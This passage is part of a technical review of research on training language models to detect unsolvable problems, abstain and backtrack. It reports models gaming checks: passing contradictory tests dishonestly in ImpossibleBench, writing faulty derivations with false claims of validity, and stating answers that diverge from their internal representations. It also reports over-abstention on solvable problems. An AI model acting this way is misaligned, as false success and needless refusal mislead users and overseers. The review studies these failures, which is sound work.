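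The penalty was supposed to prevent this, but a model that can't solve mazes would still earn slightly more by always answering "unsolvable" than by always giving a wrong route. With 59 unsolvable and 100 solvable mazes in the training set, the first strategy would earn (59 − 50)/159, or about 0.06 per maze, and the second would earn 0. However, GRPO rescales rewards, so when no attempt finds a route, a penalty of 0.5 on a solvable maze counts as much as a reward of 1 on an unsolvable one. Because the training set has more solvable mazes, this should push the model away from answering "unsolvable". The scores don't show which effect was stronger, but the false-alarm rate (how often the model calls a solvable maze unsolvable) would.

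Averaging the two scores doesn't solve the problem. After training, Qwen3-1.7B's solvable accuracy and detection rate averaged 50.9%. A program that answered "unsolvable" to everything would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second, for an average of 50%. On mazes, the trained model averaged 47.6% on the easy set and 39.5% on the hard one, both below the program's 50%.

### Contradictory mathematics problems

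Models were worst at detecting unsolvable problems on the AIME set, where Peng and colleagues had inserted a contradiction into each problem. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 21.2% of them, DeepSeek V3.2 flagged 40.3%, and GPT-5.1 at a low reasoning setting flagged 42.5%. Training raised Qwen3-4B's rate from 14.8% to 40.4%, roughly level with the larger DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1, but still less than half its rate on any of the puzzles. The second set of published scores shows higher AIME rates for all these models, but Gemini 3 Pro still flags only 34.1%.

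One explanation is that the training data included only 32 contradictory AIME problems. Another is that mathematics has no standard procedure for finding a contradiction. In a maze, the search for a route also shows when no route exists, but in the earlier competition problem a model could reach 699 without noticing the contradiction. Practice at solving problems doesn't necessarily teach a model to go back and check that every condition holds.

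Other tests have found the same weakness in earlier models. In *Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on flawed mathematics problems and found that even GPT-4o struggled. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, was more sensitive to the flaws but often produced long, meaningless responses that never reached a conclusion. Noticing a flaw and deciding to stop are evidently separate difficulties. Ma and colleagues also found that prompting and fine-tuning improved detection with only minor drawbacks.

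### New puzzles, and dead ends midway

If a model has learned something general about unsolvability, it should do better on types of puzzle it has never trained on. Peng and colleagues tested this with the 8-Puzzle and Zebra Logic. These puzzles are a stricter test than new mazes because a model can't rely on cues it learned from the training puzzles, such as a point with a single link in a Hamiltonian network.

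In the 8-Puzzle, a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame with one gap. Exactly half of the 362,880 arrangements can never reach the target order. For example, swapping the 7 and the 8 in the finished puzzle makes it unsolvable. A model can identify such cases without searching by counting the pairs of tiles that are in the wrong order, because a slide never changes whether that count is odd or even.

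A model could correctly label every starting arrangement of the 8-Puzzle as solvable or unsolvable without ever having practised backtracking from a dead end. Every slide can be undone, so a player who starts from a solvable arrangement can waste moves but never reach a dead end.

Zebra Logic consists of logic grid puzzles, in which a wrong assumption can lead to a dead end several steps later. Even in these puzzles, the final answer doesn't show whether the model made a wrong assumption, when it noticed, or which step it went back to.

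None of the UnsolvableRL results measures whether a model recognises a dead end midway through a solvable problem and backtracks from it. Both Qwen3 models' responses grew longer during training. Peng and colleagues interpret this as more thorough reasoning, but the added length could also be repetition.

The reward could still affect backtracking indirectly. A model that starts from 3, 3, 8, 8 and reaches the dead end 6, 8, 8 can declare the whole game unsolvable for −0.5, write a wrong answer for 0, or go back, find 8/3 and earn 1. The penalty discourages it from treating one dead end as proof that the game is unsolvable. But the reward for going back is the same +1 that ordinary reinforcement learning on solvable problems already gives.

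## Telling unsolvable problems from hard ones

A model trained to stop when it is stuck may give up on problems it could have solved, while a model that gets no reward for stopping will make up answers. Balancing these risks is difficult because failure alone doesn't show whether a problem is unsolvable or only too hard. In both cases the model can truthfully say that it hasn't found an answer, but it needs a proof to say that none exists.

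### Plausible answers to puzzles that are too hard

Guan and colleagues studied what models do when a puzzle exceeds their ability. They used Countdown, which is similar to the Game of 24 but has a varying target, with three to eight numbers per puzzle. By default, the five open models they tested almost never refused to answer, however hard the puzzle. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 expressed any doubt, in fewer than 1% of cases. Inviting the models to say they couldn't solve a puzzle helped some of them, but on the hardest puzzles more than 80% of futile attempts still occurred.

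In 57–68% of the futile attempts, depending on difficulty, the model gave a plausible but faulty derivation. In one case, it had to make 17 from eight numbers that included a single 6. It produced an expression that used the 6 twice, then went through the numbers one by one and wrote that it had used each exactly once. In another 30–40%, it kept proposing new combinations without end. Simple repetition fell from 13% to 2% as the puzzles got harder.

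For Qwen3-32B, the researchers also compared each refusal with the model's success rate over several attempts at the same puzzle. Even when invited to refuse, the model answered when it should have refused in 20% of cases and refused when it should have answered in 3.4%. On the hardest puzzles, it refused only about 30% of those beyond its ability and about 10% of those it could solve.

By this measure, a puzzle that the model should refuse can still have a solution. One example asks for 151 from 99, 68, 52, 37, 65, 8, 90 and 44. After training, a model tried several combinations and wrote that it could not solve the problem. That was true, but a solution exists:

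(65 + 90) + (44 − 8 × (52 + 37)) / (99 + 68) = 155 − 4 = 151

Another example shows how easily a hard problem can be confused with an unsolvable one. DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9, and gave an expression that equals 0.6. Guan and colleagues write that it should have acknowledged that it could not reach 0.3. But by their own description, Countdown allows each number to be used at most once, so 9 ÷ (5 × 6) is a solution.

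### Turning failed attempts into refusals

The training method CaRL (capability-aligned reinforcement learning) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. A model that never refuses can't learn that refusing scores higher than answering wrongly, so CaRL also creates refusals. It copies each failed attempt and replaces the final answer with an apology and a short summary of what the model tried. The training batch includes both the original, with a reward of −1, and the edited copy, with a reward of 0.

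If one of four attempts is correct, the group contains one reward of 1, three of −1, and three of 0 for the edited copies, which are refusals. GRPO gives the correct answer a score of +1.84, each refusal +0.41 and each wrong answer −1.02, so refusing becomes more likely. If three of four attempts are correct, the single edited copy scores −0.5 and refusing becomes less likely. In general, the edited copies receive positive scores only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones.

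Guan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on Countdown and tested them on new Countdown puzzles and on Sudoku, which was not in the training data. In the table, "futile reasoning" is the share of unsuccessful responses in which the model gave a wrong answer or no answer instead of refusing. The other columns are shares of all responses.

| Model and puzzle | Accuracy (%) | Refusals (%) | Futile reasoning (%) |
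|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Countdown | 59.7 → 61.0 | 13.9 → 37.2 | 65.5 → 7.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, Countdown | 63.3 → 67.3 | 7.9 → 32.5 | 78.6 → 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, Sudoku | 46.9 → 46.3 | 10.6 → 36.6 | 89.4 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, Sudoku | 50.8 → 44.9 | 18.6 → 38.9 | 80.5 → 36.0 |

The untrained models refused some Countdown puzzles here, although the earlier experiment found almost no refusals, and the paper does not explain the difference. The Sudoku refusal rates also don't match the other two columns, which imply increases from 5.6% to 30.6% for the smaller model and from 9.6% to about 35% for the larger one.

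Accuracy on Countdown rose slightly, so the new refusals mostly replaced wrong answers. But the model may still have refused some problems it could have solved, because reinforcement learning can also improve solving and so hide those losses. Ordinary training, which gives no credit for refusing, brought Qwen3-8B to 64.1%, three points above CaRL. For Qwen3-14B, CaRL did better than ordinary training on Countdown but scored 5.9 points below the untrained model on Sudoku.

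The manufactured refusals seem to matter most for the smaller model. When trained with the same rewards but no edited copies, Qwen3-8B refused 0.5% of the time and Qwen3-14B refused 24.6%. A shortage of refusals to learn from can't fully explain this gap, because the 8B model refused more often than the 14B before training.

After supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions and valid refusals, both models solved no Sudoku puzzles and refused at least 90% of the time. Their futile-reasoning rates, 5% and 10%, were the lowest in the Sudoku test, so that measure is useful only when reported with accuracy.

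CaRL teaches a model what to write at the end of a failed attempt. The edited copies keep all the failed reasoning, so they don't show the model where it should have backtracked.

### When answering pays

The penalty for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Let p be the probability that its answer is correct, and suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one −λ and abstaining 0. Answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is greater than zero when

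p > λ / (1 + λ)

CaRL uses λ = 1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when p is above 50%, the same cutoff Guan and colleagues use to decide which puzzles are beyond a model. With λ = 4 the cutoff is 80%, and with λ = 99 it is 99%. Ordinary training has λ = 0, so guessing never does worse than abstaining. The rule goes back to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should abstain.

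The formula does not depend on whether the problem has a solution. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard but solvable problem, it should abstain at λ = 1, just as it should on a problem with no solution. Such a reward therefore teaches caution, but it is not enough to teach a model to tell the two cases apart.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt has little effect on how often models abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that a wrong answer would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, even when their error rates were above 10% and abstaining on everything would have scored better.

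### What models learn near the threshold

In November 2026, Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in training in *Honesty Is a Race*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, so answering should be better on average than not answering for any penalty λ below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. They trained the model with penalties above and below that value and tested it on 500 new problems after 100 steps.

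| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

Before training, the model abstained on 2% of problems. As the penalty rose, it switched abruptly from answering nearly everything to answering almost nothing. If it had learned to apply the rule to each problem separately, abstentions would have risen gradually, starting with the problems it found hardest. At the two lower penalties, it still answered most of the problems on which its chance of being correct was below the cutoff. At the highest penalty, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

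The run at λ = 2.93 should have favoured abstaining, but the model's accuracy on the training problems it answered passed the required 75% within 40 steps, after which answering was the better choice. The model was also somewhat selective in this run, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had originally solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the others. At λ = 9.38, its accuracy also rose, to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but this was below the required 90%, and the model had stopped answering by step 80.

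A model that has stopped answering is hard to train to answer again, because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group is "I don't know". In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that as a model becomes nearly certain to choose one kind of response, the training signal that could change that choice shrinks towards zero. They trained a small network, not a language model, on mazes that all had solutions but also had an easily reached safe square with a reward of 0.4. Within a few steps, the network went to the safe square every time.

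Their remedy changes what training maximises. If c is the value of abstaining, between 0 and 1, the new objective for each problem is

(1 − c) × log P(correct) + c × log P(not wrong)

The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of a correct answer approaches zero, so the pressure to solve the problem never disappears. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models this way on mathematics. On AIME problems, their most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, but it also reduced correct answers by 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9% of answers were right at first, so the model lost at least one in seven of its correct answers. It also abstained on at least 73% of the problems.

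Training can produce selective abstention even with the simple penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 1, the model abstained on about 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% of the hard ones, and its overall error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%. With λ = 10, abstention on the easy puzzles rose to 97% around step 80, then fell back to 10% by step 300. With λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything. Because of the reversal at λ = 10, a test partway through training could be badly misleading about the result. The GSM8K runs stopped at step 100, so they can't entirely rule out a later drop in abstention.

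### Naming what is missing

Asking a model to explain why a problem can't be solved can also separate flawed problems from hard ones, because a model that is stuck on a hard problem has no flaw to name. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) built this into a reward for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On an unanswerable question, the model earns 0.3 for "I don't know" and 1.0 if it also correctly explains what is missing or wrong. On an answerable question, it earns 1 for the right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know".

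Under this reward, if the model has no chance of solving a question, abstaining has the higher expected reward once the model is more than 50% sure that the question is unanswerable and can correctly explain the flaw. If it can't explain the flaw, it has to be about 77% sure. But on a question that is answerable and too hard for the model, a guess gets at least 0 and an honest "I don't know" gets −1. CaRL does the opposite, penalising the guess but not the refusal. UnsolvableRL's separate response for problems beyond the model's ability is meant to cover both cases.

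The results in percent, on a test set covering mathematics and several other subjects, were:

| Training | Correct on answerable questions | "I don't know" on answerable questions | "I don't know" on unanswerable questions | Flaw correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Full method | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
| No penalty for false abstention | 46.1 | 36.2 | 82.4 | 63.8 |
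| No unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

Without the penalty, the model caught more unanswerable questions but wrongly abstained on over a third of the answerable ones. Training without unanswerable questions almost eliminated false abstentions and raised accuracy 10.3 points above the full method's. The full method still improved this small model on both kinds of question, but learning to detect flawed questions made it much worse at answering sound ones than it would otherwise have been.

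The extra reward for explaining the flaw accounts for little of the improvement. When Liang and colleagues removed it, the model still named the flaw in 50.2% of cases. Most of this skill came from an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. Without that round, the model trained with the full reward named the flaw in only 8.5% of cases. Explanations are also harder to verify than numerical answers. A small language model compared them with a reference during training, and o4-mini did the same in the final test.

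### Sensing a flaw and answering anyway

Some models may already detect more flawed problems than their answers suggest. Liu and colleagues interrupted five open reasoning models partway through unanswerable mathematics problems and asked for an immediate answer. On more than half of the problems where a model would otherwise have reasoned until it ran out of tokens, it correctly answered "I don't know" during at least one interruption. The models could often explain the flaw too, although they were told there was one when asked to explain it.

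The researchers also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the problem was answerable. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and ended above 80% for most models. This shows that the information is present in the activity, but not that the model uses it. The probe might also respond to superficial differences between original and altered problems.

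In a stronger test, when the probe indicated a flaw, the researchers inserted an instruction to stop if the reasoning depended on missing information. Qwen3-8B's abstention rate on unanswerable problems rose from 47.2% to 75.3%, and its accuracy on answerable ones barely changed (60.9% to 61.6%). For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, abstention rose from 16.9% to 60.9%, and accuracy fell by one point. So at least part of the difficulty is acting on the signal that the probe detects, and a reward could plausibly change how a model acts without teaching it anything new about flawed problems.

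A reward can also make a model's answers diverge from what it represents internally. In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov asked a model whether a statement followed from a set of rules, and rewarded it for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof. Some models learned to say "derivable" almost every time. A probe fitted before training could still rank the true cases above the false ones with 92–99% reliability.

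### When a false solution can pass

These methods all assume that the verifier rejects wrong answers. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) examined what happens when it doesn't. They altered programming tasks so that the automatic tests contradicted the written instructions, and told the models to follow the instructions. No program that followed the instructions could pass, but models often passed the tests anyway. On one set of tasks taken from real software projects, GPT-5 did so 54% of the time and o3 49%.

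Letting the models stop and flag the task for a person lowered those rates to 9% and 12% without further training, though Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. But if tasks like these were used in reinforcement learning with the tests as the verifier, a model would get full reward for passing dishonestly and none for reporting the contradiction.

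## Training on dead-end states and return points

When a model reaches a dead end in a solvable problem, it has to choose which earlier state to return to and find another way forward. Several research groups have trained models for this, some with questions about single states and others by collecting wrong attempts and teaching the model to recover from them. Accuracy usually rose, but it is harder to show that the models improved because they got better at leaving dead ends. In two of the experiments, most of the improvement came without any backtracking.

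### Questions about single states

Chen and colleagues also turned the two tasks in their benchmark, state checking and state transition, into training data. They prepared 10,000 questions from Sudoku, graph colouring and the Game of 24. Because a program can check every answer, they could train with GRPO. They wanted to improve models' performance in mathematics, on the theory that judging states and choosing moves are general reasoning skills.

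The main experiment used two small Qwen models already trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. One version of each model was trained on 1,000 puzzle questions and 1,000 mathematics problems, and another on 2,000 mathematics problems. The tests were GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

| Model | Extra training | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 65.5 | 45.6 |
| 1.5B | Mathematics only | 73.6 | 51.1 |
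| 1.5B | Half puzzles, half mathematics | 76.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B | None | 79.7 | 63.2 |
| 7B | Mathematics only | 82.3 | 70.7 |
| 7B | Half puzzles, half mathematics | 87.4 | 71.4 |

The mixture scored higher in all four comparisons with half as many mathematics problems. Its advantage ranged from 0.7 points for the 7B model on MATH to 5.1 points for the same model on GSM8K. Chen and colleagues give one figure for each version and no measure of variation between runs, so the 0.7-point difference may be noise.

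Puzzles worked best as a supplement to mathematics problems. With 10,000 training examples, the 1.5B model did best on GSM8K when 80% of them were mathematics. At that ratio, the mixture consistently outperformed mathematics alone from 5,000 examples onwards and peaked at 81.3% with about 12,500. With mathematics alone, adding examples stopped helping after about 7,500.

To save compute, Chen and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens in both training and testing, which is very little for models that reason at length. Under this limit, the 1.5B model scored 45.6% on MATH before training. The same model scored 83.5% on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (Kim, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). The tests are not identical, but the gap suggests that the limit cut off many answers. Some of the gain from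 training may therefore come from learning to finish sooner, and state-checking questions could be good practice for that because they need only a one-word verdict. Counting the unfinished answers before and after training would show whether the model learned to finish sooner.

The experiment also can't show that the benefit came from training on dead ends. The puzzle questions covered both solvable and unsolvable states, and both forward and backward moves. This training was compared only with training on mathematics alone and with no extra training, so the benefit could have come from puzzle practice of any kind. Training on the same number of questions about solvable states only, or on whole puzzles, would help separate these explanations. Even then, a higher mathematics score would not show whether the model had become more willing to abandon a failing line of reasoning.

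### How far back to go

In the state-transition task, the only correct response to a dead end is to undo the last move. In *From Reasoning to Super-Intelligence*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2025) argue that a solver that always goes back only one move can waste an enormous amount of time. They propose the Diligent Learner, in which a model searches depth-first and learns how far to go back after each failure.

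Their example is a proof that no positive whole numbers a, b and c without a common factor satisfy a² + b² = 6c². A solver might first try to show that one side is always larger. This works when c is the largest of the three numbers, but when c is the smallest, either side can be larger. The whole approach has failed, so the solver should return to the original problem.

The next idea is to compare remainders. Division by 2 produces no contradiction, because a and b could both be odd. Only the choice of divisor was wrong, so the solver should backtrack less far than after the first failure, keeping the idea of remainders and trying 3. A square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, and a and b can't both be multiples of 3, so a² + b² leaves 1 or 2. But 6c² leaves 0, which completes the proof.

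Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua write a line of reasoning as a chain of steps v₁, v₂, …, vₜ, where v₁ is the problem. A chain is correct if the solver can still extend it to a full solution within a maximum length, T. For a chain that has gone wrong, the best return point is step β, the largest i for which v₁, …, vᵢ is still correct.

Suppose a mistake becomes visible only ten steps after the solver makes it, and each step offers three plausible continuations. If the solver always goes back only one step at a time, it may have to try 3¹⁰, or 59,049, failed endings before it reconsiders the mistake. If it instead recognises the mistake from the first failed ending, it needs to go back only once. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, on one family of problems, the number of states visited by the depth-first search in *Tree of Thoughts* grows exponentially with problem size.

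### What the theory assumes

The Diligent Learner needs a model with two abilities. From any state that can still lead to a solution, the model must produce a correct next step with at least a fixed probability, γ. After following a wrong chain for long enough, it must also be able to learn to go back to the return point, β. The second ability relies on hindsight, since a bad step is often easier to recognise from its consequences than in advance.

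If both hold, the search stays small. The model makes at most B attempts to continue from each state, where

B = ln(T/δ) / γ, rounded up

and δ sets the acceptable risk of failure. The probability of a correct solution is then at least 1 − 4δ, and the model makes at most (B − 1)(T − 1) returns. With γ = 0.2, T = 20 and δ = 0.05, B is 30. The model succeeds at least 80% of the time and never needs more than 551 returns. If it could not go back at all, and every step had a 20% chance of being right, it would complete an 18-step solution about once in four trillion attempts.

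In its basic form, this guarantee requires the model to choose the right return point almost every time. With the same numbers, it may choose wrongly only once in 4,000 times. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua relax this requirement by distinguishing two kinds of error. A model that doesn't go back far enough lands on another dead state and can go back again, which increases the number of returns by only a constant factor. A model that goes back too far throws away correct steps and has to find them again. They compare going back too far to landing on a long chute in Chutes and Ladders, and recommend training the model to err on the side of going back too little.

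The first assumption may not hold on long problems. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Building as a Path to "Superintelligence"*, measured γ on a task of reconstructing a logic circuit, where each step is harder than the last. For small models, γ fell faster than linearly with depth, and the leading models were only partly robust. In the example above, a fall in γ from 0.2 to 0.02 would raise attempts per state from 30 to 300.

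A model may also fail to recognize a dead end after reaching it. On the lost Bolt Unscrew boards in *LongPuzzleBench*, where no move worked any more, GPT-5.6 Sol often attributed the failure to a missed click. The Diligent Learner guards against this by forcing a return whenever a chain reaches length T, but this helps only if the maximum solution length is known.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also doubt that ordinary reinforcement learning would discover backtracking. In one of their examples, a path begins with a choice between two rows of points, only one of which leads to the exit. Every later step is easy, so a model trained on correct paths reaches the end of the wrong row about half the time. Its training paths never included that position or a return to the start. Rewarding correct answers can't reinforce going back if the model never tries it.

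If reinforcement learning can amplify backtracking but not create it, this result is compatible with Wei and Kim's proof that such a reward can teach backtracking. The model in their proof starts by giving every available move the same probability, including the move back, so it already makes some returns that training can strengthen. The model also never learns to remember failures, so each time it returns to the fork, it chooses at random among all the branches, including the one it just left.

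### From failed branches to training examples

Beresnev and colleagues turned the theory into a working system, Pyligent, and tested it on path-finding, Sudoku and block-stacking tasks. The system uses supervised fine-tuning throughout and repeats the following cycle:

1. The model trains on correct solutions, which teach it the format and give it some chance of producing a valid next step.
2. It receives the first part of a correct solution and writes several continuations of its own, typically five.
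3. A verifier checks every step and records where and why each continuation fails.
4. A program converts the results into examples. Successful branches show the model how to continue. Failed branches become examples of returning.
5. The model trains on these examples, and the cycle starts again from an earlier point in the solution.

Suppose step 1 is correct, the model makes an error at step 2, and the verifier first rejects the branch at step 4. The training input is the whole branch, including the bad steps, and the target output is a command to return to step 1, along with the verifier's reason for the rejection. A rule that always returns to the parent step would have sent the model to step 3, which is already a dead end.

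The cycle begins with the last step of each solution and works backwards, so the model starts with short, easy searches and has practised the later steps by the time it has to find a whole solution. The cycle also lets the model learn from its own mistakes, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider important because a teacher's errors may not resemble the student's.

Pyligent's return points are less certain than the labels in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, where a program searched everything below a state. Pyligent sends the model back to where the failed branch diverged. If a later state could also have led to a solution that no attempt found, the example would teach the model to go back too far, which is the more serious kind of error.

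When the trained model issues a return command, a program deletes everything after the return point. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prefer to leave no record of the failure, because a model trained on clean chains may behave unpredictably when its input contains old mistakes. Beresnev and colleagues compromise by inserting a short note with the reason for the failure and the first and last steps of the abandoned branch. They also put artificial notes in the training examples so that the model learns to continue after one.

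They compared Pyligent with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions. The figures are percentages of problems solved, averaged over three runs:

| Task and model | No extra training | Correct solutions only | Pyligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graphs, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0 | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty, Qwen3-4B | 11 | 65 | 82 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest puzzles, Qwen3-4B | 0 | 48 | 66 |
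| Blocksworld, Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 29.4 | 50.4 |

The paper's abstract puts the gain in Blocksworld at 13 points, but its detailed results give 21.

Pyligent also helped when each Sudoku step included a written explanation, raising the share of mixed puzzles solved from 31% to 58%. Both figures are lower than those for Sudoku without explanations, so the extra text seems to have made the task harder. The verifier checked the grids but not the explanations.

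### Recovery in the hidden graphs

The clearest evidence that Pyligent teaches recovery comes from the hidden-graph task, where the model must find a path but sees only the exits from its current position, so it can't plan its route in advance.

After training on 300 graphs, the Pyligent model used an average of 11.0 actions, compared with 24.2 for the model trained only on correct paths. The correct paths averaged five actions. The Pyligent model backtracked about twice per graph, and the other model about once every two graphs. The Pyligent model returned to the latest state that could still lead to the goal in 47.7% of its backtracks, compared with 23.2% for the other model.

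Beresnev and colleagues use a separate category for returns that obey the format but don't repair the branch, either because they land on another wrong state or because nothing was wrong in the first place. Only about 11% of the runs with at least one such return reached the goal, even though a return that falls short should in theory do little harm, because the model can go back again. Part of the reason may be that the model made these errors on harder graphs.

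The baseline in this test is weak because correct paths contain no returns. Beresnev and colleagues did not test a stronger one, such as reinforcement learning on the same graphs.

### Better planning without backtracking

In Blocksworld, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one at a time. Pyligent solved 25.2% of the test tasks that the model trained on correct plans did not, but only a little over 11% of those successes involved backtracking. In the rest, Pyligent went straight to a solution, so the training had mostly improved its planning.

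This makes sense for Blocksworld, where every legal move can be reversed. A poor move wastes time but doesn't make the goal unreachable, so the model can often repair a plan by moving forward. Backtracking became more common in successful runs as the tasks got longer. At 28 actions, about half of the successful runs used it, though few runs succeeded at that length.

The model without extra training went back about 114 times per task but solved none of the tasks, so the number of returns is a poor measure of performance.

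Pyligent could improve forward planning through its training data, which includes new successful continuations as well as failures, or through its many rounds of training. To separate these effects, Beresnev and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B once on everything Pyligent had collected from the mixed Sudoku puzzles. It solved 69% or 74% of the test puzzles, depending on how the system had explored, compared with 82% and 81% for the models that went through the full cycle. A model trained only on correct solutions solved 65%.

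The collected data therefore accounts for less than half of the gain with one method of exploration and a little over half with the other. The rest comes from repeating the cycle, perhaps because the examples continue to reflect the model's current mistakes or because the model gets more training. Running the full cycle with the new successes but without the failures would show what the failures contribute.

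Two further tests on Sudoku varied how the models learned from failures. Adding the short notes clearly raised the share of puzzles solved, which suggests a model benefits from knowing what it has just tried. Tripling the number of passes through the failed branches made the returns more accurate but usually lowered the share of puzzles solved by models in the full cycle. The single-pass models did not show this drop. Beresnev and colleagues conclude that a model learns to issue a valid return command more easily than it learns when to give up and how to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same difficulty in Bolt Unscrew, where a hint got it to restart but not to play better.

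### A learned signal to step back

In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler design called self-backtracking. They added a backtrack token to the model's vocabulary and trained the model to write it immediately after a wrong step. For the game 3, 3, 8, 8, a training example could contain the problem, the bad first step 3 + 3 = 6, and then the backtrack token.

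Ordinary fine-tuning on such an example would also teach the model to write 3 + 3. Yang and colleagues avoid this by leaving the wrong step out of the training objective. For each example, training minimises

−log p(correct beginning | problem) − log p(backtrack | problem, correct beginning, wrong step)

The model sees the mistake and learns how to respond to it, but training never raises the model's probability of making it. The model also trains on an equal number of complete correct solutions.

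A program inserted the mistakes, so they weren't the model's own. Only one in five was a search error, meaning a legal step that led away from the solution. The others were wrong calculations or steps that used numbers the player didn't have, so most of the examples taught the model to notice broken rules rather than hidden dead ends.

Even the search errors may include some good moves. The program treated a step as wrong if it didn't match the reference solution, but many of these puzzles have more than one solution. An exhaustive search from the resulting state would have been a safer test.

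During testing, the model writes N attempts. A program sets aside those that contain the backtrack signal, takes some back one step and lets the model try again. It can repeat this b times. Finally, it chooses the attempt the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length. The method always steps back to the parent, but this is only a small drawback in puzzles with four numbers and three moves.

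Yang and colleagues tested two Llama 3.2 models on Countdown with target numbers that had not appeared in training. The table shows the percentage solved:

| Training and method of answering | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions, one answer | 28.9 | 32.7 |
| Backtracking examples included, one answer | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| Backtracking examples included, 32 attempts, no step back | 72.1 | 58.1 |
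| Backtracking examples included, 32 attempts, one step back | 73.8 | 62.0 |

The headline gain of more than 40 points for the 1B model is the difference between the first and last rows. In the intermediate rows, the backtracking examples didn't help when the model wrote a single answer. Nearly all of the gain appeared when it made 32 attempts and the program could drop those with the backtrack signal. Stepping back then added only 1.6 points for the smaller model and 3.9 for the larger.

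Yang and colleagues suggest that the signal works as a judgment of the current state and so does the job of a separate reward model. This is a useful form of state checking, but it isn't recovery. How much the signal itself contributes is unclear, because they didn't give the model trained on correct solutions the same 32 attempts and selection method. In a related test, the 1B model reached at most about 41% when a reward model chose the best of several answers. Performance fell as the number of answers grew, which suggests that the reward model was choosing badly.

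More opportunities to step back brought little further improvement, because the new attempts were too similar to one another. Training on more failure examples didn't help either. When Yang and colleagues changed the mixture from two correct solutions per backtracking example to one correct solution per four backtracking examples, the 1B model's accuracy on familiar targets with eight attempts and no step back fell from 66.7% to 65.1%.

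They also trained the models on the correct solutions that this search had found. After one round, the 1B model's accuracy when giving a single answer rose by about 40 points, almost to the level of the full search. It had learned to avoid many of the wrong steps in the first place. In the published version of *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a maze-navigation task and report that the method improved performance and efficiency on it.

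### Starting from a wrong partial solution

Kim and colleagues' method, failure-prefix conditioning, uses reinforcement learning. The model receives a problem and the beginning of a wrong attempt, and must continue from there. It earns a reward only if its final answer is correct. The method gives the model no backtrack command or labelled return point.

The method is meant for problems that a model has nearly mastered. If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, all 16 attempts in a GRPO group will be correct about 44% of the time, and the model learns nothing from that group. The rare failures are informative, but the model spends most of its training repeating successes. Starting the model from a failure makes the same problem harder.

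Kim and colleagues generated 128 attempts at each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, using the same 1.5B model as Chen and colleagues. They selected the 2,147 problems that the model solved between 121 and 127 times, took one wrong attempt at each, and cut it at nine points from 10% to 90% of its length. They then measured how often the model still reached the right answer from each cut, and kept the cut with the success rate closest to 50%. For a reward of 0 or 1, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. This is largest at p = 0.5, so cuts with a success rate near 50% give GRPO the most to learn from.

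These starting points are better described as misleading states than as strict dead ends. The easiest continuation is often wrong, but the model can always write that it has made a mistake and begin again, and it succeeds from about half of these states. Some may not contain an error yet.

The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests of varying difficulty:

| Extra training | Accuracy (%) |
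|---|---|
| None | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 MATH problems | 40.9 |
| The 2,147 nearly mastered problems, from the start | 40.7 |
| The same problems, from wrong partial solutions | 44.5 |
| 2,147 new problems of medium difficulty, from the start | 44.0 |

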